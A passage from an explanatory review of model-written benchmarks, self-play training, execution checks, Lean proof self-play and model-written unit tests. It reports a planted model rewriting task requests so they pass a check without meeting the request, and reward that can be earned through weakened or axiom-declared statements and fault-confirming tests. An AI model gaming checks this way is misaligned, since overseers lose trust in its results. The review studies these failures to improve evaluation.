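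Some of this may happen because a model overlooks the same bug when writing and when grading, not because it favors familiar writing. Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups. That check doesn't rule out blind spots specific to GPT-5. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted some scores by about ten points out of 100. In the instruction-following experiment, a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

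Style does appear to matter when there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections of story constraints from a shared list, so the judges saw none of the selecting model's prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Judges scored a selection higher when a label attributed it to them, even if the label was false. Hiding names is therefore sensible, but Ansari and colleagues' results suggest it does little when each model writes its answers in its own style.

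### When the rankings survive

A benchmark can give misleading scores and still put models in roughly the right order. In *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), 25 models wrote 62,899 documents to specifications that fixed each one's subject and genre. The answer key came from the specifications, so the writing models didn't choose it. A simple subject classifier, trained and tested on each collection separately, scored 0.88 out of 1 on these documents but only 0.51 on human-written book passages and 0.56 on library catalogue records. The documents still ranked 24 embedding models, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as search, in much the same order as the two human-made collections did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.77, where 1 would mean identical order.

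The embedding models hadn't written any of the documents, so this result doesn't show whether models do better on text they wrote. Bommarito also had four language models classify the documents, and they had no consistent advantage on those written by models in their own family. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who traced most self-bias to the answer keys.

Rankings are also more reliable when models differ widely. Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three open models in the same order on their Bemba benchmarks, although each favoured itself over its two close rivals. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the comparison between models stayed stable whichever judge graded them, even though some of the tested models were also judges.

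Model-written tests are safer for comparing settings of one system than for comparing different models. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examined systems that look up documents before answering. The same retrieval settings mostly came out best on model-written and human-written tests, but the best language model often differed. GPT-4o wrote the model-written tests, and their style may have favoured it.

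Current models also struggle to write benchmarks that correctly rank models of similar ability. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 16 hours each to write cheaper substitutes for two benchmarks of programming and command-line work. The five could see seven models' real scores and adjust their tests to match. The finished tests put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. For one of the two benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among those seven models, but only 14% of the pairs that included at least one of three models whose scores it hadn't seen.

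Accurate scores didn't guarantee a correct ranking there either. One test by DeepSeek-V4-Flash estimated the models' real scores to within three percentage points on average but ranked only 43% of the pairs correctly, presumably because the real scores were close together. Wrong answer keys also remain a problem. While revising its test, Claude Opus 4.7 found that some of its expected outputs were wrong because it had overlooked how the JSON data format converts one kind of Python list into another.

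A model-written benchmark is still useful for tuning one system's settings or screening out much weaker models, preferably when several models write the questions and the answer keys come from an outside source. It is a poor way to choose between the model that wrote it and another of similar ability. If the two score three points apart, a few wrong keys per hundred questions could decide which one ranks higher.

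## Checking answers by running code or proofs

For some questions, a developer can get the answer key by running code instead of relying on a model, a person or a document. An *execution check* runs a program or a proof checker to obtain or confirm an answer. Unlike a model judge, Python gives the same output however plausible the solver's explanation looks.

### How Absolute Zero makes its keys

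Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built self-play around the Python interpreter. One model plays both roles, and the simplest kind of task has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program on that input, and the output becomes the key.
3. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output without running anything.
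4. Python compares the prediction with the key, and training rewards both roles.

A task is valid only if the program runs without an error, avoids a list of risky packages, and gives the same output twice. The second run is meant to exclude programs that depend on chance. In another kind of task, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Any input that produces that output counts as correct.

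Absolute Zero rewards the proposer with 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875. R-Zero would give very little for a question on which the solver makes the same mistake 92% of the time, because the answers mostly agree. Absolute Zero would give about 0.9 for it if at least one attempt succeeds. This rewards the proposer for finding tasks that expose the solver's misconceptions about Python.

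The training used no human-written tasks but raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. Llama-3.1-8B's combined average rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the Qwen model, so the benefit depends heavily on the starting model.

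In these output-prediction tasks, the solver has to predict what a program prints, so running the program gives the correct answer. The task is still sound if the proposer wants to count prices up to and including a limit but writes code that leaves out prices equal to it.

Absolute Zero's third kind of task has less protection against these errors. The proposer takes an existing program, writes new inputs for it, and adds a plain-language message describing it. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works on the hidden half. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the message, so it may not match the program. If the message describes selecting prices "at most" a limit but the program excludes prices equal to the limit, a solver that follows the message correctly can fail on the hidden pairs. The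 visible pairs might reveal the mismatch, but a solver that misreads "at most" the same way as the proposer can pass even if they don't.

### Misconceptions about Python and about wording

Running code shows what a program does, but not whether the program does what the question asked. Chauhan and colleagues studied these two problems separately, using Qwen3-4B-Base. In their Python tasks, the solver sees a program and predicts its output, as in Absolute Zero. In their wording tasks, the proposer writes a one-sentence specification and a program that implements it, but the solver sees only the specification and one function call.

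They followed four misconceptions:

| Misconception | Example | Wrong answer | Right answer | Rate before self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact halves round away from zero | `round(54.5)` | 55 | 54 | 61% |
| Whole-number division drops the fraction | `-7 // 2` | −3 | −4 | 41% |
| "At most n" means below n | at most 7 in [4, 7, 9, 7] | 1 | 3 | 75% or 92% |
| "The k-th smallest" counts from zero | 2nd smallest of 3, 5, 8 | 8 | 5 | 99–100% |

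The model already had the two misconceptions about Python. The second also affects remainders, so the model gives −1 for `-7 % 2`, where Python gives 1. The researchers used fine-tuning to instill both misconceptions, since the original model showed them on only 12% and 5% of samples. The stronger fine-tuning used 500 examples of each misconception in each of two formats, and the weaker used 100.

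In each round of self-play, the model received 3,000 requests for tasks, about 30% of them on the targeted misconceptions. It then trained on its own matching solutions. Most runs lasted three rounds, and the researchers ran each setting twice. The training sets were small, with 76 to 466 examples per round in most of the wording runs, so training at a laboratory's scale might give different results.

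### Three conditions for a correction

For a given task, let y be the true answer, b the answer that the misconception predicts, k the key, and h the number of the solver's eight attempts that match the key. Chauhan and colleagues give three conditions that some task must meet before training can correct the misconception directly:

- *The task touches the misconception*: b ≠ y. If the misconception happens to give the right answer, the task can't expose it.
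- *The key contradicts the misconception*: k ≠ b. For training to move the model towards the truth, the key must also be correct, so k = y.
- *The solver sometimes produces the key*: 1 ≤ h ≤ 7, the range that the difficulty filter keeps.

In the "at most 7" question, an answer key produced by the model's own program fails the second condition. The correct key fails the third condition if no attempt gives the answer 3.

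Developers can count how many tasks meet each condition, but those counts don't fully predict how error rates will change. One control run included no training tasks that touched the rounding misconception, yet the share of wrongly rounded answers fell from 61% to 37%. In a repeat of that run, it fell only from 62% to 56%.

### The model's own code or another model's

For the wording tasks, the researchers compared two ways of computing a key. They either ran the proposer's own program or gave the specification to the original model, from before the planting, and ran the program it wrote. In a control run, they used the model's own programs but trained it only on unrelated topics.

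The table shows the share of true answers after three rounds, on test items where the "at most" misreading gives a wrong answer. Before self-play, the share was 3% with strong planting and 5% with weak planting.

| Run | Key from the model's own code | Unrelated topics only | Key from the original model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second run | 1% | 2% | 28% |
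| Weak planting, first run | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second run | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Only the answer keys from the original model's code helped, and they helped in all four runs. The first run reached 88% after three more rounds. The size of the effect is much less certain, because two runs with the same planted model ended at 58% and 28%.

In the rounds the researchers audited, these keys matched the true count on 88% to 94% of the tasks they could check. On the rest, the original model's program crashed because it treated plain numbers as objects with a price attached. The crash left no answer for any attempt to match, so those tasks were never used for training.

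Measuring only how often a misreading appears isn't enough, because a drop doesn't always mean more correct answers. With weak planting, the "at most" misreading fell from 75% to 61% in one control run and to 71% in the other, although neither run trained on any relevant task. The share of true answers didn't rise, because the model had only replaced some misread counts with other wrong ones.

Chauhan and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a separate key-writer can achieve, because they knew that the original model lacked the planted misreading. A developer facing unknown errors wouldn't know which model to choose. The original model also sometimes made the other misreading, counting from zero when it wrote keys for "k-th smallest" tasks. It did this on 5% to 8% of those tasks in the strongly planted runs and on 26% to 34% in the weakly planted ones.

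Running the code worked much better for misconceptions about Python itself. After three rounds with answer keys produced by running the code, the rounding error fell from about 61% to 4% in both runs. The division error fell from about 41% to 10% in one run and 6% in the other. The control runs ended at 37% and 56% for rounding and at 33% and 39% for division, so general drift can't explain the improvement. Running the code only to reject tasks whose stated answers were wrong also reduced both errors.

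The proposer wrote fewer useful tasks as training went on. In one run with executed keys, tasks involving the rounding misconception fell from 60 to 20 by the third round, and those involving the division misconception fell from 128 to 24. Meanwhile, the model more often treated `int("3.0")` as valid, though Python raises an error for it. This mistake, which the researchers hadn't targeted, rose from 14% of answers to between 19% and 38% across the Python runs.

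### When the right answer almost never appears

Correct answer keys did little to fix the "k-th smallest" misreading, which the planted model gave almost every time. If a solver gets the right answer on 1% of independent attempts, all eight attempts will miss it about 92% of the time. When that happens, the filter discards the task.

In the first round of one run with a strongly planted misreading, the original model's code gave the right key for 395 of 428 "k-th smallest" tasks, but only one of these tasks passed the filter. Over six rounds, 73 passed, including four with a misread key. The misreading rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The filter is responsible for this small drop, because nearly all the keys contradicted the misreading.

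The "at most" misreading was weaker, and correcting it let more tasks pass the filter. In the run that reached 58% true answers, nine relevant tasks passed in the first round, 38 in the second and 76 in the third. But training on more tasks didn't always produce a larger correction, as one weakly planted run trained on 195 tasks and reached only 29% true answers.

The "k-th smallest" misreading became less common in one run, and Chauhan and colleagues don't know why. After four rounds it was at 90%, compared with 98% in a run that differed only in one filtering rule, and after the fifth it fell to 61%. When the decline began, only eight "k-th smallest" tasks had entered training, two of them with the wrong key. After that, 42 more tasks passed the filter in one round and 133 in the next. The researchers suggest that extra attempts, hints or a worked demonstration could be used to start a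 correction deliberately, but they didn't test any of these.

### A new rule in place of the old one

A model can stop making one mistake and learn another. The planted model usually gave the right count when the limit wasn't in the list, because "at most 7" and "below 7" then give the same count. As training corrected the misreading, the model began to get these lists wrong by counting the next value above the limit. For [4, 9, 12] and a limit of 7, the right count is 1, but a model that makes this mistake also counts the 9 and gives 2.

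In the run with the largest correction, the share of answers that were too high on such lists rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. In the other three runs, the share reached 18% to 24% after three rounds. When the answer keys came from the model's own code, the share stayed at or below 7%.

After three rounds in the run with the largest correction, the model overcounted on 78% of attempts when the next value was one above the limit, and on about 30% when the next value was further away. It never overcounted on the 12 test lists with no value above the limit, so it hadn't simply learned to add one.

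The researchers call this kind of error a *replacement rule*, a new rule that fits the cases used for the correction but fails elsewhere. They suggest three sources for it, which their data can't separate:

- The corrective tasks were one-sided. Of 10,924 "at most" tasks in the runs with the original model's keys, only four left the limit out of the list. Counting values up to the limit and counting up to the nearest value at or above it give the same answer on all the others.
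- The filter looked only at final answers. In one solution, the model listed the values below 9 as 7, 1, 13 and 7 and answered 4. The count matched the key, although 13 is plainly not below 9. Of 840 training solutions that the researchers could parse, 95 included a value above the limit and still reached the key.
- The fine-tuning examples that planted the misreading always had the limit in the list, which may have taught the model to expect it there.

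Something similar happened with remainders. Python gives 1 for `-7 % 2`, but dropping the fraction from the quotient gives a remainder of −1, so adding the divisor, 2, corrects the error. This works in every case that exposes the misconception, but it fails when the division is exact. For example, `-90 % 9` is 0, but the model increasingly gave 9. On exact divisions with a negative number, it gave the divisor as the remainder on 29% to 38% of attempts after training with executed or execution-confirmed keys, up from 10%. It also did this on 19% of attempts in one of the two control runs, so the corrective tasks can't be the only cause.

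The model adopted a replacement rule for rounding in only one of the two runs whose answer keys came from running code. In that run, it rounded halves such as 55.5 towards zero, giving 55 instead of 56, on 22% of attempts, up from 6%. The run scored 88%, the same as its control, on a test with equal numbers of halves like 54.5 and halves like 55.5. The other run scored 96%, compared with 78% for its control. A test containing only numbers like 54.5 would have shown a large advantage for both runs.

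A test of a correction therefore needs *neighbouring cases*, which are similar to the cases that expose the misconception, except that the misconception gives the right answer on them. Without them, the run that reached 88% true answers on the "at most" test would have looked like a nearly complete repair. In that run, the number of lists without the limit that the model counted correctly, based on its single most likely answers, fell from 37 to 23 out of 50.

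### Asking for the missing cases

If one-sided tasks cause the replacement rule, training on neighbouring cases should reduce it. Chauhan and colleagues tried to test this by asking the planted model for tasks in which the limit doesn't appear in the list. All 2,061 tasks that they could check had the limit in the list.

The planted model had put the request into the specification instead. Some tasks added a condition, such as "assuming no value is exactly n", and then used a list that contained n, so the specification no longer determined an answer. Others changed the definition, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". That clause makes the misread count the correct answer to the question as written, so an answer key computed with another model's code agrees with it too.

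The original model rewrote requests in the same way. When the prompts asked for the limit to be missing, it left the limit out in 46 of 170 checkable tasks (27%). In the other 124, it added a condition to 31 and changed the definition in 36. When the prompts didn't ask for the limit to be missing, it left the limit out in 79 of 150 tasks (53%). The explicit request seems to have made the omission less common, although this comparison comes from a single round.

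The rewriting also made the researchers' check fail. They had assumed that the limit was missing whenever the two programs gave the same key, because "at most" and "below" give the same count when the limit is missing. But the programs also agreed when the specification excluded the limit, so the check selected the rewritten tasks, and one of the two runs trained on dozens of them per round. After three rounds, only 14% of answers were true in one run and 10% in the other, so it is still unknown whether real neighbouring cases would prevent the replacement rule.

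A developer can avoid this failure by inspecting the inputs directly. A short script can check whether 7 is in a list. A script cannot as easily check whether a plain-language specification has changed the question. An independently written key does not help, because whoever writes it works from the same specification.

### Self-play with proofs

In a formal language such as Lean, a theorem is stated precisely enough for a computer to read, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if it establishes that exact statement.

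Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained one model to write both theorems and proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads a known theorem, its proof and a smaller result used in that proof, then writes a related statement.
2. The solver writes 32 proofs for each new statement, and 32 for each theorem from an existing collection that it hasn't yet proved.
3. Lean checks the proofs.
4. The solver trains on correct proofs of statements that it proved in fewer than half its attempts. The proposer trains on statements that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

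The researchers also remove statements whose shortest proof is very short compared with the statement, to discourage complicated statements with easy proofs. They give more weight to new statements that resemble the unproved theorems in the collection, so that the proposer's statements don't narrow to one topic.

After 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, the model had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements. The previous best result was 13.2%. The proposer helped by supplying statements that the solver could prove. At one point in a related experiment with the proof checker Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the collection's unproved statements succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's statements.

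The proposer writes its theorems directly in the formal language, so there is no plain-language question that could be mistranslated. The theorems can still be pointless, like the one that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, when the remainder is always 0. Its proof is valid, and at worst the solver learns little from it.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies the idea to programming. The proposer writes a formal specification, the solver writes code with any proof it needs, and a verifier checks that the code meets the specification. A program that violates the specification can't pass, but a passing program may still not do what the user asked if the specification doesn't capture the request.

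### A valid proof of the wrong statement

LeanWorkbook's statements are plain-language problems translated into Lean. Dong and Ma examined 20 that their model hadn't proved. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven of the 20 were provable. Some of the others were unprovable because the original problem had left out an assumption. From this small sample, they estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 39% and 69% of the collection.

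A *misformalised* statement fails to capture the intended claim. Some causes are easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and Lean also defines 2/0 as 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, includes an attempt to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The definition required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including those above the polynomial's degree, where the coefficient is 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial qualified, so a theorem stating that all such polynomials have some property would be true whatever the property was.

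The plain-language source can also cause errors by leaving an assumption unstated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the textbook example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Mathematicians take for granted that the set isn't empty. A literal translation covers the empty set, which has no point where a maximum could occur, so the formal statement is false. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of a leading model's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

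Errors of this kind also turn up in widely used benchmarks. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. These totals don't give an error rate, because many of the versions overlap and most of the warnings only mark possible faults. Half of the 398 confirmed faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms, so a solver can "prove" them by citing them.

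Whether a bad statement can mislead training depends on the kind of fault. A false statement has no proof, so it wastes attempts and lowers scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with confirmed faults, and neither model solved any. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three problems and the other solved two. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the solver can prove it and earn a reward without answering the original question. A statement with contradictory assumptions is dangerous for the same reason, since anything can be proved from a contradiction.

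An audit in *Formal Conjectures* found that at least 14 of 100 statements in one fixed test set didn't match their source. Seven had changed slightly without getting easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. People with relevant expertise review every contribution to that collection, so unreviewed translations by a model might well be worse.

A score can change substantially when proofs have to answer the original question. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examines a benchmark of 488 competition problems, each written in both plain language and Lean. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems. The researchers had one model translate the plain-language problems into Lean and another prove the translated statements. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. The score fell to 49.2%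 when proofs of heavily simplified problems didn't count. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%, which suggests that most of the original gap came from faults in the benchmark.

Model judges were poor at catching bad translations. An automated judge approved about 97% of one translation model's output, while human experts approved 63% on one half of the benchmark and 70% on the other.

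If one model translates a question into Lean and then proves the translation, the same misreading can shape both steps, and Lean will accept the proof. These studies show that bad translations are common and that a successful proof doesn't reveal them, but none measures how often the same misreading shapes both steps.

The checking software can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let an incomplete proof pass without the usual warning. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and stricter tools now check which axioms a proof uses.

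Proof attempts can help find bad statements if a person examines the results. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs automated provers on its collection, and the proofs and disproofs mostly expose misformalised statements. It has fixed 291 so far. Contributors also add small test statements with known answers. For example, a test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

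These tests do the same job as neighbouring cases, but working out what a proof means for the original problem can still take work. The AI system Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124 in 2025, but accounts of the result disagree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the proof exploits a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof didn't rely on it.

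The meaning of a proof is clearer when people have settled the formal statement beforehand. OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions to the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The formal version of the proof uses the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only imports, labels and notation, so the system that found the answer hadn't chosen the wording of the question.

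## Code and tests written by the same model

When a coding assistant writes both a program and its unit tests, it also writes the expected output for each test. If it misreads "at most 7" in the earlier example, the program returns 1 and the expected output is also 1. The test passes, but this shows only that the program and the test agree.

A model's own tests can also miss faults even when the model has understood the specification, because it may implement every requirement but test only some of them. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), models built three services and wrote their own tests. The programs were correct, but when the researchers seeded 46 faults in them, the builder's tests caught fewer of them than a verifier did when working from the specification in a fresh conversation.

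### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a faulty program affects the tests that a model writes after it. They used five models and three sets of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974 introductory exercises) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use software libraries). Each task comes with a reference program and tests. The researchers collected faulty programs in four steps:

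1. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the description alone.
2. The researchers ran the benchmark's tests and kept programs that gave a wrong output, leaving out those that crashed.
3. They discarded programs that failed more than half the tests.
4. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests in two ways. In the test-first version, a new conversation contained only the task description. In the code-first version, the conversation already contained the request for a program and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

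Tests written before the code detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after it detected about 14%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected subtle faults, so neither measures how many ordinary bugs such tests would catch. The difference is more informative and was statistically significant for every model. The table shows how many percentage points detection fell compared with tests written from the description alone.

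| Model | Code shown with the description | Code shown, with chain-of-thought prompting | Code earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.9 |

*Chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests, didn't help. It made GPT-4.1-mini's results considerably worse and changed the other models' results by about one point at most. Having the model question and revise its own tests didn't close the gap either, even though Claude wrote 7,789 tests that way, compared with 4,374 from the description alone.

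Once the code was visible, the models made little use of the description. Adding the description to the code improved fault detection by only 1.9 points on average. On MBPP, the researchers also tried three ways of weakening the descriptions. Tests based on the weakened descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests based on the full description and the code.

The expected outputs are the most likely explanation. Test-first and code-first tests both executed more than 95% of the programs' lines on average. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the others, yet they detected more faults. The other tests must often have reached the fault without marking it as wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but didn't check the expected outputs directly.

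### Copied faults and shared misreadings

A model may write a wrong expected output because it copies the fault from the code in front of it, or because it misreads the task in the same way twice. Writing the tests first, in a separate conversation, prevents the copying but not the misreading, because a model that takes "at most" to mean "below" will expect a count of 1 whether or not it has seen any code.

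The test-first models still missed about three-quarters of the faults. Shared misreadings probably explain some of these misses, but the experiment can't show how many. The researchers had chosen faults that few tests expose, so the models' tests may often not have reached them. And if all five models tested the same faulty program for each task, as the description of the method suggests, a model was often testing another model's mistake.

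*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) separates the two causes more clearly, using real Java bugs. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 methods from open-source projects. When the prompt contained the buggy method, 3.84% of the tests confirmed the bug, meaning they passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one. The share was 0.46% when the prompt contained the corrected method, and 1.62% when it contained only the surrounding code, such as the method's name and inputs. Seeing the buggy method more than doubled the rate compared with seeing only the surrounding code, but models also wrote tests that confirmed the bug without having seen it.

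Reasoning models were more susceptible, with 4.61% of their tests confirming the bug, compared with 2.94% for other models. The share of tests that exposed the bug fell from 2.98% to 2.52% when the only change was hiding the code. It rose to 4.50% when a model first described what the method was meant to do and the tests were based on that description instead of the code.

Faults copied into tests can persist through later changes to real software. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, then had a model write tests for the altered code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Many test-writing tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would discard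 the tests that reveal a fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

Writing tests first also depends on a complete specification. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, never showed the code to the model that wrote the tests. When that model had only a short request and an instruction to cover edge cases, its tests wrongly failed 33% of correct programs. When it also had the specification's rules, its tests failed no correct programs, and the share of repaired programs that were correct was 38 percentage points higher. The short requests deliberately left out some rules, so this gap reflects missing information more than misreading. On algorithmic problems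 with complete descriptions, the extra rules made no difference.

Current models still make many errors when they write tests from a specification. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the correct human-written program passed 56% of the test suites by Claude Fable 5 and 30% of those by GPT-5.6. Fable 5's suites also rejected only 13% of the wrong programs the model had written for the same requests. The 13% figure comes from seven code repositories, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 29%.

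It is unclear whether a model's tests miss its own mistakes more often than other models' tests do. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines how models repair programs after a software library has changed. Models that misread the library's release note tended to write tests that matched the misreading. But on average, a model's own tests let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs, while tests by other models let through 18.7%. The comparison is rough because some models wrote valid tests for many more tasks than others.

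### Choosing the program that agrees with the most tests

An influential early method uses agreement between programs and tests to choose an answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, have one model write both, in four steps:

1. The model writes many programs for a problem, typically 100, and separately writes up to 500 tests without seeing the programs.
2. A computer runs every program on every test.
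3. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. The group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
4. CodeT picks a program from the group with the highest score.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the share of problems solved with a single program rose from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. The method needs no human-written tests, and because the model writes the tests without seeing the code, it can't copy the code's faults into them.

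CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. If the model misreads the problem the same way across samples, the second assumption fails, and the model also writes tests that support the wrong programs.

One HumanEval problem is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. CodeT scored each group of programs by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298. Another 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. They passed more tests, 226, but because there were fewer of them, they scored only 6,780, and CodeT chose the correct answer.

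CodeT's rule picked a wrong program in another problem, which asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The wording, "sum( first index value, last index value)", can also suggest adding up everything from the first value to the last. Four programs did that and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 474.

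For the list [1, 3, 4], the first and last values add up to 5, so the correct result is [1, 3, 4]. The misreading uses the sum of all three values, 8, which gives [4, 3, 1]. A test that expects [4, 3, 1] counts in favour of the wrong programs.

Such failures were common with a weaker model, code-cushman-001. For 53 of the 164 problems, it wrote at least one correct program that CodeT didn't rank first. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

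### Training on self-written tests

Sol-Ver turns the same kind of agreement into training data. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B generate roughly 103,000 programming problems, along with programs and tests for them. The tests' expected outputs came from a majority vote among the model's answers. If at least one program passed all the tests for a problem, Sol-Ver treated that program and the tests as correct. The model first learned to imitate these examples, then to prefer them to rejected ones.

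No human-written test checks this training signal. Once a program and a test agree, Sol-Ver treats every other expected output for that input as a rejected example. In the "at most" case, training would make the model more likely to give the wrong count of 1 and less likely to give the correct count of 3.

Accuracy on human-written tests nevertheless improved over three rounds, from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The model's accuracy at predicting the expected outputs in those benchmarks also rose, from 42.7% to 51.8% on MBPP and from 20.1% to 41.5% on LiveCodeBench. One printed test concerns the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds. The model's expected output was 3 in the first round, 61 in the second and the correct 63 in the third. Requiring programs and tests to agree can filter out many such calculation errors,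 because the errors vary between attempts.

The results depended on requiring programs to pass every test. Before training, using the model's tests to choose among its programs lowered MBPP accuracy from 38.6% to 35.0%. In the first round of training, only 45% of the examples produced a program that passed all its tests. Also accepting programs that passed just some of the tests yielded about twice as many training pairs, but MBPP accuracy after that round was 36.0% instead of 40.8%.

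CURE, by contrast, uses tests from outside the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models on 4,500 competition problems that came with tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program's reward is the number of supplied tests it passes, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The model's tests are rewarded for rejecting wrong programs if they accept every correct one, and penalized if they reject a correct program and accept wrong ones.

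This reward comes from a condition for when more self-written tests help to choose a correct program over a wrong one:

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀ > 0

Here p_u is the probability that a test is correct, p₀₁ is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If μ is positive, adding tests makes the correct program increasingly certain to pass more of them than a wrong program does.

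Suppose a model misreads "at most" in 92% of its tests and gets the other 8% right. If every test list contains the limit, a program with the same misreading passes 92% of the tests, while a correct program passes only 8%. Then μ = 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, and more tests make the wrong choice more certain.

CURE can use the supplied tests to penalise the misread ones, but only when at least one of the 16 programs is correct. If each program has an 8% chance of being correct, all 16 will be wrong about 26% of the time, and nothing will then identify the misread tests as wrong.

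Across five benchmarks and two model sizes, CURE raised the average accuracy of self-written tests by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of single programs by 5.3 points. It raised accuracy by 9.0 points when the model used 16 self-written tests to choose the best of 16 programs.

Wang and colleagues then used a four-billion-parameter model trained with CURE to write the tests for another model's training. Over 150 steps, the second model improved about as much as it did with the supplied tests. This run needed no supplied tests, but the model that wrote its tests had already learned from supplied tests during its own training.

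## Filtering self-written tasks before training

Sol-Ver trained on a self-written program only if it passed every test the same model had written. For any question with a short answer, developers can use a similar check called a *consistency filter*, which keeps a task only if repeated or reworded attempts agree on its answer. The filter needs no interpreter, document or second model. It removes many wrong answer keys, but very few of those that come from a stable misconception.

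### How a consistency filter works

Most consistency filters combine some of these steps:

1. *Hide the proposer's answer.* The model solves the question in a new conversation that contains nothing else. Otherwise it might just repeat the answer in front of it, as Zhou's judges tended to do.
2. *Repeat the attempt.* The model answers several times, so that random slips have a chance to show up as different answers.
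3. *Reword the question.* The model restates the question and solves the new version. If the answer changes, the original wording was probably ambiguous.
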